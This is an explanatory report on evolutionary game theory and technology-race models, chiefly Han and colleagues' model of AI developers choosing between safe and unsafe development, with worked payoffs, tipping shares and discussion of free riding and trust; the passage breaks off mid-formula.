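# The evolutionary game theory of regulation: how unsafe behaviour can win when safe behaviour would be better for all

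## What evolutionary game theory studies, and why selection need not raise average payoff

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of populations whose members interact and tend over time to adopt whichever behaviour earns more. Biologists developed it to explain animal conflict, with John Maynard Smith and George Price setting out the basic ideas in 1973. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have since used it to study conventions, norms and markets, and a recent branch deals with regulation. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers of a new technology, who can each take safety precautions or skip them to go faster. For some combinations of risk and speed, developers who copy their more successful rivals all end up skipping the precautions, although they would earn more on average if everyone took them.

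It seems paradoxical that everyone can end up poorer when successful behaviour spreads. Two simple games show how this happens, and the explanation is not specific to technology.

### Games and equilibria

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff can represent money, offspring or any other measure of how well the player does. A best response is a strategy that gives a player at least as high a payoff as any alternative, given what the others are doing. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The players may still all prefer another combination that they could reach only by changing strategies together.

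Classical game theory derives equilibrium from the reasoning of players who know the payoffs, hold consistent preferences over every possible gamble, and expect the same of one another. Real people often don't meet these assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) mentions experiments in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Evolutionary game theory doesn't require players to reason. In *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003), each member of a population follows some strategy, and strategies with high payoffs spread by inheritance, learning or copying. The theory studies the resulting feedback loop, in which payoffs depend on how common each strategy is, and how common each strategy is depends on past payoffs.

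For a population, the Nash condition turns out to be slightly too weak, because it permits ties. Suppose two players who both choose strategy 1 earn 2 each, and every other combination pays 1 each. A population in which everyone plays strategy 2 is at a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching alone. But a lone newcomer with strategy 1 loses nothing either, and once there are two such newcomers they can meet, earn 2, and multiply. Maynard Smith closed this gap with the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Let π(a, b) be the payoff to strategy a against strategy b. A strategy s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m, one of two conditions holds:

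- π(s, s) > π(m, s), so that newcomers do worse than residents when they meet residents; or
- π(s, s) = π(m, s) and π(s, m) > π(m, m), so that newcomers tie with residents at first but do worse once they start meeting each other.

A small group of newcomers shrinks against an evolutionarily stable strategy, but a larger group can take over if its share of the population exceeds what Hofbauer and Sigmund call an "invasion barrier".

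### The replicator equation

An ESS describes a resting place and leaves out the route to it. The most widely used description of the route is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker published in 1978:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population that plays strategy i, πᵢ is that strategy's average payoff in the present mix, and π̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows at a rate equal to the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average, and shrinks if its payoff is below average.

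The replicator equation came from biology, but it also follows from a rule about copying. Suppose each player occasionally compares payoffs with another member of the population picked at random. If that member earned more, the player adopts their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. With two strategies whose shares are x and 1 − x, players of the first strategy comparing themselves with players of the second make up a proportion x(1 − x) of these comparisons, and the reverse case makes up an equal proportion. Only the lower earner switches, so x changes at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)(π₁ − π₂), which is the replicator equation for two strategies. Schlag proved the general result in 1998.

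Ignoring ties, selection between two strategies can follow only three patterns. If one strategy earns more whatever the mix, it takes over. If each earns more when it is rare, the two settle into a stable mixture. If each earns more when it is common, the winner depends on the starting mix.

Copying cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is using, so a population with no defectors stays that way until somebody tries defection, by mistake or as an experiment.

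### What "selection" means for firms

Firms have no genes, so selection must mean something different for them. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, gave an early account: profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whether the profitable ones planned their success or stumbled on it. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the cars on that road are still moving. If the petrol stations then move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes too, although no driver has changed course.

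Selection in this sense works through exit, as loss-making firms close, and through entry, as new firms arrive with different habits. It also works through imitation, which Alchian added to the model after showing how much chance alone could do. Models of technology races rely mainly on imitation. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models AI companies and their regulators, justifies this by supposing that both will spend time learning whom to copy, and it treats the evolutionary approach as a useful first approximation. Papers use different terms for developers copying one another. Han and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "social dynamics" select unsafe development, while Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, described the same result in terms of "natural selection".

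Two features of Alchian's account apply to the rest of this report. First, success is relative. A firm has to beat its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody runs hard. Second, selection acts on profit, so harm to outsiders affects which practices spread only if it reduces the profit of the firm that caused it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In both games, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R (for reward), and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T (for temptation) and the cooperator gets S (for sucker).

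In the prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet both players prefer R to P. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, gives the example of two tired men in a rowing boat, each with his own pair of oars. They would rather get back across the lake than camp where they are. But each prefers to rest whether or not the other rows, so they camp.

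In the stag hunt, R > T ≥ P > S, so the best response is to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a deer together or catch a hare alone. In an example that goes back to David Hume, the two men now sit side by side with one oar each. If only one rows, the boat turns in circles and his effort is wasted, but each is glad to row if the other will.

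When members of a population are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma, defection takes over from any starting mix that contains a defector. In the stag hunt, either behaviour can win, depending on the starting share of cooperators. The prisoner's dilemma has one evolutionarily stable strategy, and the stag hunt has two.

### How selection lowers the average

Take a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, and let x be the share of cooperators in a large population that pairs off at random. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and otherwise gets nothing, so cooperators earn 3x on average. Defectors earn 5x + 1(1 − x), or 1 + 4x. The gap between them is 1 + x in the defectors' favour, and it is positive at every value of x. Weighting the two payoffs by their shares gives the population average:

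x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²

| Share of cooperators | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.70 | 4.60 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.29 |
| 0% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average payoff falls steadily from 3, when everyone cooperates, to 1, when everyone defects, because 1 + 3x − x² gets smaller whenever x does. Yet at every step, everyone who switches is copying someone who earns more. A cooperator who earns 2.70 in the first row sees a defector earning 4.60 and starts defecting. By the third row, defectors earn 1.40, about half of what that cooperator earned before switching.

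This happens because a strategy's payoff depends on how common the other strategies are, which biologists call frequency dependence. When one player switches from cooperating to defecting, that player's payoff goes up, but everyone who might meet them now has a slightly worse population to draw partners from. *How frequency-dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue*, a review, separates these two effects algebraically. Applying its method to a population of 100, split evenly between cooperators and defectors, shows that the switcher gains about 1.5. The other cooperators lose about 0.03 each and the other defectors about 0.04 each, or roughly 3.5 in total. The loss is more than twice the gain, but it falls on other players, and the copying rule doesn't account for it.

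Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, uses the same division to clear up a confusion about Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930. The theorem equates the rise in average fitness due to natural selection with the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance is never negative, many readers took the theorem to mean that populations always improve, and then dismissed it when models showed otherwise. Fisher meant only the direct effect, the switcher's 1.5. He counted the damage to everyone's surroundings separately, as deterioration of the environment. Gardner adds that the population average is a poor guide to where a population is heading. Selection favours whichever strategy does better than the other, and in the prisoner's dilemma this moves the population away from the state with the highest average.

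Players who worked out their best response to the current mix would also defect, as would the fully rational players of classical game theory, so the decline is not due to the stupidity of copying.

### How general the result is

Average payoff does rise reliably in some settings. If each strategy earns a fixed amount regardless of what others do, better strategies replace worse ones and the average rises. The same holds in what Hofbauer and Sigmund call partnership games, where both players in an encounter receive the same payoff, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The stable states of these games are local maxima of average payoff, but a population can still settle at one when another would give it a higher average.

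Outside such cases, declines in average payoff are not rare. Huang, Werner and Traulsen (2012), in *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness*, modelled a new type with random payoffs appearing in a uniform population. They drew three payoffs independently from one distribution: the newcomer's against residents, the newcomer's against its own kind, and the residents' against the newcomer. The probabilities of a rise and a fall in the average depend only on θ, the chance that such a draw exceeds what residents earn among themselves. The average rises with probability 2θ² − θ³ and falls with probability θ − 2θ² + θ³. In the remaining cases the newcomer dies out. If θ is 0.1, a fall is about four times as likely as a rise (8.1% against 1.9%), and falls stay more likely until θ reaches about 0.29. Independent draws are a strong assumption. The more similar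 a type's payoffs are against different partners, the closer the model comes to the fixed-payoff case, in which the average cannot fall.

The success of defection also depends on the assumption that players are paired at random. Skyrms argues that every explanation of cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma works by making cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Repetition can do this. Skyrms takes a dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2 (for R, S, T and P) and allows two strategies. One always defects. The other, tit for tat, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. After each round, a pair has a 60% chance of playing another. On average, two tit-for-tat players earn 7.5 each over all their rounds, and two defectors earn 5 each. In a mixed pair, the defector earns 7 and the tit-for-tat player 4. Against a tit-for-tat player, tit for tat now earns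 more than defection, and the dilemma has become a stag hunt. But tit for tat spreads only if it starts with more than two thirds of the population, so an even split still ends in universal defection.

In a stag hunt, a population can get stuck in the worse of two stable states. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, sets the payoff for hunting hare at 3 whatever the other hunter does, for hunting stag together at 4, and for hunting stag alone at 0. Stag hunters then do better only when they make up more than three quarters of the population. If they start at 70%, they get an average of 2.8 against the hare hunters' 3, so their share shrinks. The population's average payoff falls from 2.86 to about 2.4, then rises to 3 as everyone comes to hunt hare, although everyone would get 4 if all hunted stag. Under the replicator equation, the population cannot return to hunting stag, because a few stag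 hunters among many hare hunters get almost nothing. Chance can eventually push a finite population out of either state, but with these payoffs, and when accidents are rare, it spends nearly all its time hunting hare.

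## The technology race model: players, payoffs and risk

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt come with set payoffs, but the payoffs in a technology race depend on how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions, how often skipping them ends badly, and what the winner gets. Han and colleagues worked out these payoffs in *To regulate or not* (final version 2020), and most later evolutionary work on technology races extends their model.

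### Earlier models, and what this one covers

Economists have studied patent races since at least the 1970s. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, sum up the classic finding that competition can speed up innovation and lead firms to move early.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first true AI, in which a team can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between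 teams.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level σ by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth σe more to it than seeing a rival win. But if it wins, which happens one time in n, its chance of causing a disaster is higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance at σ = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With two teams and μ = e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, 80% do. Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster is always least likely when the teams know nothing about capabilities.

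In that model, teams choose once, in equilibrium, and a disaster leaves all of them with nothing. In Han and colleagues' model, developers choose every round, earn revenue during the race and copy more successful rivals. A setback ruins only the developer who took the risk.

Han and colleagues wrote about AI, though they don't insist that an AI race is under way, and they point out that a widespread belief in a race can be enough to start one. The model contains nothing specific to AI. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) also intend it to cover patent races, drug companies that might depart from safe trial protocols to reach the market first, and the race to develop Covid-19 vaccines. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) concede in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation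 in AI development* that vaccines fit less well. A vaccine maker collects the prize only after showing the authorities that it followed the safety procedures, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually just release the product.

### The parameters

Two developers from a large population meet at random and race to complete a technology. In each round, each of them works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and goes more slowly. Seven numbers describe the race:

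| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| B | Prize for finishing first, which developers split if they tie | 10,000 |
| W | Average number of rounds that a safe developer needs | 100 |
| b | Round benefit: revenue from intermediate products, which the two developers share | 4 |
| c | Cost of taking precautions for one round | 1 |
| s | Speed of unsafe work, when safe work has speed 1 | 1.5 |
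| p_r | Chance that a developer who is always unsafe loses everything it gained | 0.6 |
| p_fo | Chance in each round that unsafe work comes to light and earns nothing that round | 0 or 0.5 |

The example values all appear in Han and colleagues' calculations. Nobody has estimated them from real companies. Han and colleagues say they built a model because data on the AI race are lacking.

The length of the race is uncertain. After each round, the developers need another with probability ω, so the race lasts W = 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average. For an average of 100 rounds, ω is 0.99. An unsafe developer finishes in W/s rounds on average, or about 67 in the example.

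Unsafe work carries two risks, and one leads to a much larger loss than the other. With probability p_fo, which represents a simple form of regulation, a developer's unsafe work is found out, and the developer loses one round's revenue but stays in the race. A developer that suffers a setback loses everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback is proportional to the share of rounds in which the developer was unsafe, so a developer that is unsafe in half the rounds has a 0.3 chance of a setback when p_r is 0.6.

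### One round

In each round the developers divide the round benefit b in proportion to their speeds. Working safely reduces a developer's payoff by c, so two safe developers get b/2 − c each. If one is safe and the other unsafe, their speeds are 1 and s, so the safe developer gets b/(s + 1) − c and the unsafe one gets sb/(s + 1). If somebody notices the unsafe work, the unsafe developer instead gets nothing and the safe one gets b − c.

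When both developers are unsafe, each earns a payoff only if it isn't found out, which has probability 1 − p_fo. It then gets b/2 if the rival also isn't found out, and b if the rival is. Its average payoff is (1 − p_fo)[(1 − p_fo)b/2 + p_fo·b] = (1 − p_fo²)b/2.

| Developer | Rival | Payoff for the round | If p_fo = 0 | If p_fo = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo)b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c | 0.6 | 1.8 |
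| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_fo)sb/(s + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo²)b/2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Without detection, unsafe work earns more whatever the rival does. But a single round is not a prisoner's dilemma, because two unsafe developers also earn more than two safe ones, since they split the same revenue and save the cost of precautions. Any reason to prefer safety must come from setbacks, which the one-round payoffs leave out. With a 50% chance of detection, the best response depends on the rival's behaviour. Unsafe work still earns more against a safe rival (1.2 versus 1.0), but safe work earns more against an unsafe one (1.8 versus 1.5), because the safe developer takes the whole market whenever the rival's unsafe work is detected.

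### The whole race

Han and colleagues compare three strategies. A safe developer takes precautions in every round and an unsafe one never does. A conditionally safe developer plays tit for tat, starting safe and then copying the rival's previous move.

Payoffs for the whole race are averaged per round, so the same prize is worth more per round to a developer who finishes sooner. Two safe developers finish together after W rounds and split B, so each gets B/2W per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize after only W/s rounds, which gives sB/W per round. In the example, the unsafe winner collects 10,000 in about 67 rounds, or 150 per round, while each of two safe developers collects 5,000 in 100 rounds, or 50 per round. The winner gets three times as much per round because it doesn't share the prize (a factor of 2) and finishes sooner (a factor of 1.5). Two unsafe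 developers share the prize but also finish sooner, so each gets sB/2W, or 75 per round.

Counting payoffs per round makes sense if a developer who finishes early can go straight on to another race, but it is less obvious that society gains in the same proportion. Some later versions of the game avoid this issue by awarding a single prize when the race ends, so the size of the prize doesn't depend on speed. Fernández Domingos and Han did this with human players, and Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) did it with language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

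Write π(S,S), π(S,U), π(U,S) and π(U,U) for the four one-round payoffs, with the developer's own action first. The matrix for the whole race is then:

| | Against safe | Against unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | B/2W + π(S,S) | π(S,U) | B/2W + π(S,S) |
| Unsafe | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + π(U,S)] | (1 − p_r)[sB/2W + π(U,U)] | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + m(U)] |
| Conditionally safe | B/2W + π(S,S) | m(C) | B/2W + π(S,S) |

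The terms m(U) and m(C) are the average revenues when an unsafe developer meets a conditionally safe one. They play one round as unsafe against safe, and both are unsafe for the remaining W/s − 1 rounds:

m(U) = (s/W)[π(U,S) + (W/s − 1)π(U,U)]

m(C) = (s/W)[π(S,U) + (W/s − 1)π(U,U)]

With the example values and no detection, the matrix becomes:

| | Against safe | Against unsafe | Against conditionally safe |
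|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51.0 | 0.6 | 51.0 |
| Unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 | 60.8 |
| Conditionally safe | 51.0 | 2.0 | 51.0 |

The conditionally safe developer does almost as badly against an unsafe rival as the safe developer does. It falls half a step behind in the first round, moves at the rival's speed from then on, and never catches up, so it gets none of the prize. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat works because each round of retaliation lowers the defector's payoff. In the race, the lead gained in the first round decides who gets the prize of 10,000, and retaliation afterwards affects only the revenue of later rounds.

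The payoff of 2.0 in the bottom row includes no deduction for setbacks, even though the conditionally safe developer cuts corners in every round but the first. This is most likely because only a winner can suffer a setback. In their paper on incentives, Han and colleagues tie the risk to precautions that the winning team skipped, and in the game that Pham and colleagues use, a company that finishes behind keeps its revenue no matter how unsafe it was.

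### Early and late races

The matrix adds the prize per round (B/W) to the benefit per round (b), and the game changes with their relative size. A race is early when the prize per round is far larger than the benefit (B/W ≫ b) and late when it is far smaller (B/W ≪ b). Han and colleagues usually keep the prize at 10,000 and the benefit per round at 4 and vary the number of rounds, as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) does. The prize is then worth 100 per round in a race of 100 rounds, which is early, and 0.01 per round in a race of a million rounds, which is late. The two incomes are equal at 2,500 rounds.

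Despite the name, whether a race is early depends only on the ratio of the prize to the number of rounds. If the prize were a billion, a race of a million rounds would still be early, because the prize would be worth 1,000 per round. A developer who expects a very large prize can therefore be in an early race even when the finish is far away.

In a late race the prize is negligible, and the payoffs reduce to one-round revenue, which unsafe developers keep with probability 1 − p_r. Speed then affects only how a safe and an unsafe developer divide the market. With a million rounds, no detection and the other example values, two safe developers earn about 1.0 each and two unsafe ones about 0.8. When a safe developer competes with an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 0.6 and the unsafe one 0.97.

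The missing deduction for setbacks does matter in late races. When an unsafe developer meets a conditionally safe one in a late race, both are unsafe in all but one round, yet the unsafe developer earns about 0.8 and the conditionally safe one about 2.0. So part of the advantage of conditional safety in late races comes from this accounting rule rather than from retaliation.

### The early race in one number

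In an early race the revenue terms are small enough to drop. The remaining payoffs are B/2W for a safe developer against a safe one, 0 for a safe developer against an unsafe one, (1 − p_r)sB/W for an unsafe developer against a safe one, and (1 − p_r)sB/2W for each of two unsafe developers. Every nonzero term contains B/2W, so dividing by it changes the scale of the payoffs and leaves their order alone. With q = s(1 − p_r), the result is:

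| | Against safe | Against unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2q | q |

The number q is the risk-adjusted speed. An unsafe developer reaches the prize s times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. The second row has a 2 because a developer who beats a safe rival doesn't share the prize.

If s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, then q = 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer earns 1.2 and a safe one earns 1. Against an unsafe rival, an unsafe developer earns 0.6 and a safe one earns nothing. An unsafe developer therefore earns more whatever its rival does, but two unsafe developers earn only 0.6 each, while two safe ones would earn 1 each. Dividing the entries of the full matrix by 50 gives nearly the same figures, with 1.02 and 0.01 in the top row (safe) and 1.22 and 0.62 in the second (unsafe).

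Different technologies can have the same q. Cutting corners might triple a developer's speed with an 80% chance of ruin, or raise its speed by 20% with a 50% chance of ruin. In both cases q is 0.6, and the two are the same game in an early race.

Conditional safety has no separate row because, without the revenue terms, it earns exactly what unconditional safety earns. The safety cost, the round benefit and the chance of detection, p_fo, also drop out. In the example, raising the chance of detection from 0 to 50% lowers an unsafe developer's payoff against a safe one only from 61.0 to 60.5, because detection does not affect the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher rule, under which a developer whose unsafe work is detected loses its revenue for many rounds afterwards. The result for the early race was the same, for the same reason.

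In another variant, a setback also destroys a fraction γ of the safe rival's payoff, so the rival keeps 1 − γp_r of it on average. This makes no difference in an early race either, because a safe developer who loses to an unsafe one earns almost nothing anyway. The payoffs still leave out harm to anyone outside the race.

### Assumptions behind the payoffs

The model gives all developers equal resources, and they can gain speed only by skipping precautions. A real company, by contrast, might hire more engineers and be both safer and faster than its rivals. The model also assumes that a developer who always takes precautions never suffers a setback. If some accidents happened despite precautions, the safe payoff of 1 would be lower, and unsafe work would look better by comparison.

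In the model, unsafe behaviour does not change W, the amount of work the technology requires. Han and colleagues name this as a limitation, because repeated violations, once discovered, or public distrust of the technology might lengthen the race. They add that a distant goal such as artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a broad range of tasks) will probably require developers to solve several subproblems on different timescales, while the model treats the whole effort as one race.

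The basic model has two competitors, but Han and colleagues extend it to N. If k developers are safe, the combined speed of all N is D = k + s(N − k). In a round without detection, each safe developer earns b/D − c and each unsafe one earns sb/D. The unsafe developers split the prize, and safe developers get a share only when all N are safe. The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises the winner-takes-all prize used in most such models, since advanced AI may support several solutions side by side.

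The payoffs also assume that the prize disappears when an unsafe winner loses everything in a setback, so the safe runner-up still gets nothing. Han and colleagues don't include this assumption among their limitations. By contrast, a safe developer takes the whole round benefit when a rival's unsafe work is detected. If the prize also passed to the runner-up, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival would win it with probability p_r after W rounds, and would earn 2p_r instead of 0. With p_r = 0.6, that is 1.2, while two unsafe developers would earn 0.96 each, because one would sometimes survive the other's setback and take the whole prize. Safety would then be the better response to an unsafe rival, and unsafe development could no longer take over the whole population. The original payoffs suit a disaster that discredits the technology for everyone, such as an accident that leads governments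 to ban it, much better than they suit the bankruptcy of a single careless company.

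## How an unsafe equilibrium can coexist with a better safe outcome

Han and colleagues describe races in which developers would earn more if all were safe, but copying leads them all to be unsafe. This description covers two situations. In one, universal safety does not last once a single developer cuts corners, because that developer earns more than the rest and they copy it. In the other, universal safety would last if developers reached it, but so would universal unsafe development, so a population that starts out unsafe stays unsafe.

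### The two situations in an early race

In the simplified early race, where q is the risk-adjusted speed, a safe developer earns 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, and an unsafe developer earns 2q and q. Three results follow:

- Universal unsafe development is an equilibrium whenever q > 0, because a developer who becomes safe alone drops from q to 0.
- Universal safety pays more than universal unsafe development when q < 1.
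- Universal safety is an equilibrium only when q < 1/2, because a developer who cuts corners alone goes from 1 to 2q.

| Risk-adjusted speed | p_r if s = 1.5 | Pays developers more | Equilibria | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q > 1 | Below 0.33 | All unsafe | All unsafe | No dilemma |
| 1/2 < q < 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | All safe | All unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| q < 1/2 | Above 0.67 | All safe | All safe, all unsafe | Stag hunt |

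The line at q = 1/2 follows from the payoffs that Han and colleagues published, but they don't draw a boundary there. Their "dilemma zone" runs from q = 1 down to q = 1/3, so it contains the whole prisoner's dilemma and part of the stag hunt. It ends at 1/3 because the equilibrium that wins in the long run changes at that point.

The prisoner's dilemma arises because a developer who cuts corners alone collects the whole prize instead of half. If an unsafe winner had to give half the prize to the runner-up, it would earn only q against a safe rival, and universal safety would be an equilibrium whenever it was the better outcome.

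Han, Santos and colleagues argue in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that rewards and punishments are much harder to get right in this race than in a prisoner's dilemma. The race is itself a prisoner's dilemma for q between 1/2 and 1, but a regulator doesn't know q, and so can't tell whether it falls in that range. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection by definition, so a regulator at least knows that cooperation is worth encouraging. In the race, a regulator who overestimates the risk may suppress unsafe development when q is above 1 and developers would earn more by going faster. Han and colleagues add that the data needed to estimate risk and speed usually don't exist early in a technology's development.

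### The tipping share

In the stag hunt, the outcome depends on how many developers are safe to begin with. Let x be the share of safe developers in a large population that meets at random. A safe developer earns 1 if its rival is safe and nothing otherwise, so it earns x on average. An unsafe developer earns 2qx + q(1 − x), or q(1 + x). The two are equal when

x* = q/(1 − q)

Safe developers earn more than unsafe ones when their share of the population is above this tipping share, so their share grows; below it, their share shrinks. At q = 1/2 the tipping share reaches 1 and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

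These are the tipping shares for a speed of 1.5, with a column for races between five developers:

| p_r | q | Tipping share, two developers | Tipping share, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.82 | None |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.87 |

When the probability of a setback is 0.75 and each race has two developers, the outcome depends on what share of the population is safe at the start. If 70% are safe, safe developers earn 0.70 on average and unsafe ones about 0.64, so safety spreads until everyone is safe and earns 1. If only half are safe, safe developers earn 0.50 and unsafe ones about 0.56, so unsafe development spreads until everyone is unsafe and earns 0.375.

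The unsafe equilibrium persists even when the risk of ruin is high. At a setback probability of 0.90, developers in an all-unsafe population earn 0.15 each, and they would earn more than six times as much if all were safe. But a developer who becomes safe alone loses every race and earns nothing.

Including the revenue that the simplified matrix leaves out changes the results little. With the example values from the previous section and no detection, the tipping shares for two developers become 0.81, 0.59 and 0.17. Unsafe development by everyone also stops being an equilibrium against unconditional safety once the setback probability exceeds about 0.992, because a safe developer who loses the race still earns some revenue during it.

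The number of developers matters far more. When N developers race, a lone corner-cutter stands to win the whole prize instead of a 1/N share, so universal safety is an equilibrium only if q < 1/N. With five developers and a speed of 1.5, that requires a setback probability above about 0.87. Even at 0.90, safety spreads only if about 87% of developers are already safe, compared with 18% when they race in pairs, because each safe developer needs four safe rivals instead of one. (The threshold share x solves xᴺ⁻¹ = q(1 + x + … + xᴺ⁻¹), which gives q/(1 − q) for two developers.)

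The stag hunt also depends on the assumption that a setback destroys the prize, so a safe company gets nothing when its unsafe rival fails. If the prize passed to the safe runner-up instead, safety would be the best response to both safe and unsafe rivals whenever q is below 1/2. Safe behaviour would then spread from any starting point, and there would be no stag hunt.

### Is an unsafe developer a free rider?

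A company that skips safety work is a free rider only if others do that work. A free rider enjoys a benefit that others produce but contributes nothing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes this from the free rider problem, which arises when each member of a group has an incentive not to contribute to something the group has to produce together. If some members contribute anyway, the others free ride on them. If nobody contributes, the group has a free rider problem, but nobody is free riding because there is no benefit to enjoy. A population in which every developer is unsafe therefore has no free riders.

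An unsafe developer with a safe rival profits from the rival's choice, earning 2q rather than the q it would earn against an unsafe rival, but it isn't free riding in the strict sense. In the basic model, precautions protect only the developer who takes them. The unsafe developer profits because its rival is slow, which lets it take a prize it would otherwise have had to share. If the rival were careful and equally fast, the unsafe developer would gain nothing from the rival's care.

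The race could be a free rider problem in the broad sense if the shared benefit is restraint itself, meaning a race in which nobody has to risk ruin. The Stanford Encyclopedia does count holding back as a way of contributing, as when polluters limit their emissions. However, the unsafe developer doesn't get the benefit for free, because it runs the full risk of ruin itself.

Free riding in the strict sense arises when one developer's precautions protect others. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a disaster caused by the winner leaves every team with nothing, so the winner's precautions protect all of them. A team that skimps on safety can therefore benefit from a careful rival's precautions if that rival wins, but only if it considers the rival's success better than a disaster.

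Harm to bystanders from accidents is not enough for an unsafe equilibrium to coexist with a better safe outcome. In Han and colleagues' variant where a setback also destroys part of the rival's payoff, only safe rivals suffer this extra loss. An unsafe developer is equally likely to survive whether its rival is safe or not, so the rival's precautions don't protect it.

### When safety protects everyone

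In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) model AI researchers who belong to groups, such as laboratories, and each decide whether to follow an ethical norm. Following it costs a researcher a fraction c of their initial wealth. If enough members of the group follow the norm, nobody suffers a further loss. If too few do, then with probability r everyone in the group loses a fraction m of their wealth. A researcher who ignores the norm avoids the cost of following it but gets the same protection as the rest of the group.

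Consider a group of five that needs three contributors. Each member starts with 100, contributing costs 10, and failure brings a 50% chance of losing 80, for an expected loss of 40. A member's choice affects the outcome only when exactly two others contribute:

| Others who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from not contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 or 4 | 90 | 100 |

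The group therefore has one kind of equilibrium where nobody contributes and another where three contribute and two free ride. In a large population that forms such groups at random, contributors earn more than free riders when they make up between about 29% and 71% of the population. Contributors disappear if their share starts below 29%, but settle at about 71% if it starts above that. Unlike the race, this game has no equilibrium in which everybody cooperates. Universal cooperation would not be the best outcome either, since the fourth and fifth contributors pay 10 each and add no protection. If contributing costs 20 instead of 10, the mixture disappears and free riding takes over from any starting share, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma.

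Under LaCroix and Mohseni's payoffs, a member has an incentive to cooperate when their contribution would complete the required number, although they introduce their subject as a dilemma in which no one has an individual incentive. The Stanford Encyclopedia says more generally that a free rider problem need not be a prisoner's dilemma, since people may be willing to contribute when few others do and the benefit is important.

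Larger groups make cooperation harder in both models. A single researcher's contribution is unlikely to decide whether a large group succeeds, while in a large race a single unsafe rival is enough to take the whole prize. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend seeking agreement in small, decentralised groups, which makes sense if each group's precautions protect its own members. This doesn't help companies in a race, because a small group of safe developers still loses to any unsafe developer outside the group.

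Enforcement can create free riding even when unsafe behaviour endangers only the developer who chooses it. If safe developers give up some of their own payoff to punish unsafe ones, a safe developer who does not punish still benefits from the deterrence.

### What trust can change

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition could lead AI companies to invest less in safety than the companies themselves would prefer. They analyse a game between two companies without fixing the order of the payoffs. Let a company get A if both cooperate, E if it cooperates alone, D if it defects alone, and M if both defect. A company that expects its rival to cooperate with probability t should cooperate if

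tA + (1 − t)E > tD + (1 − t)M

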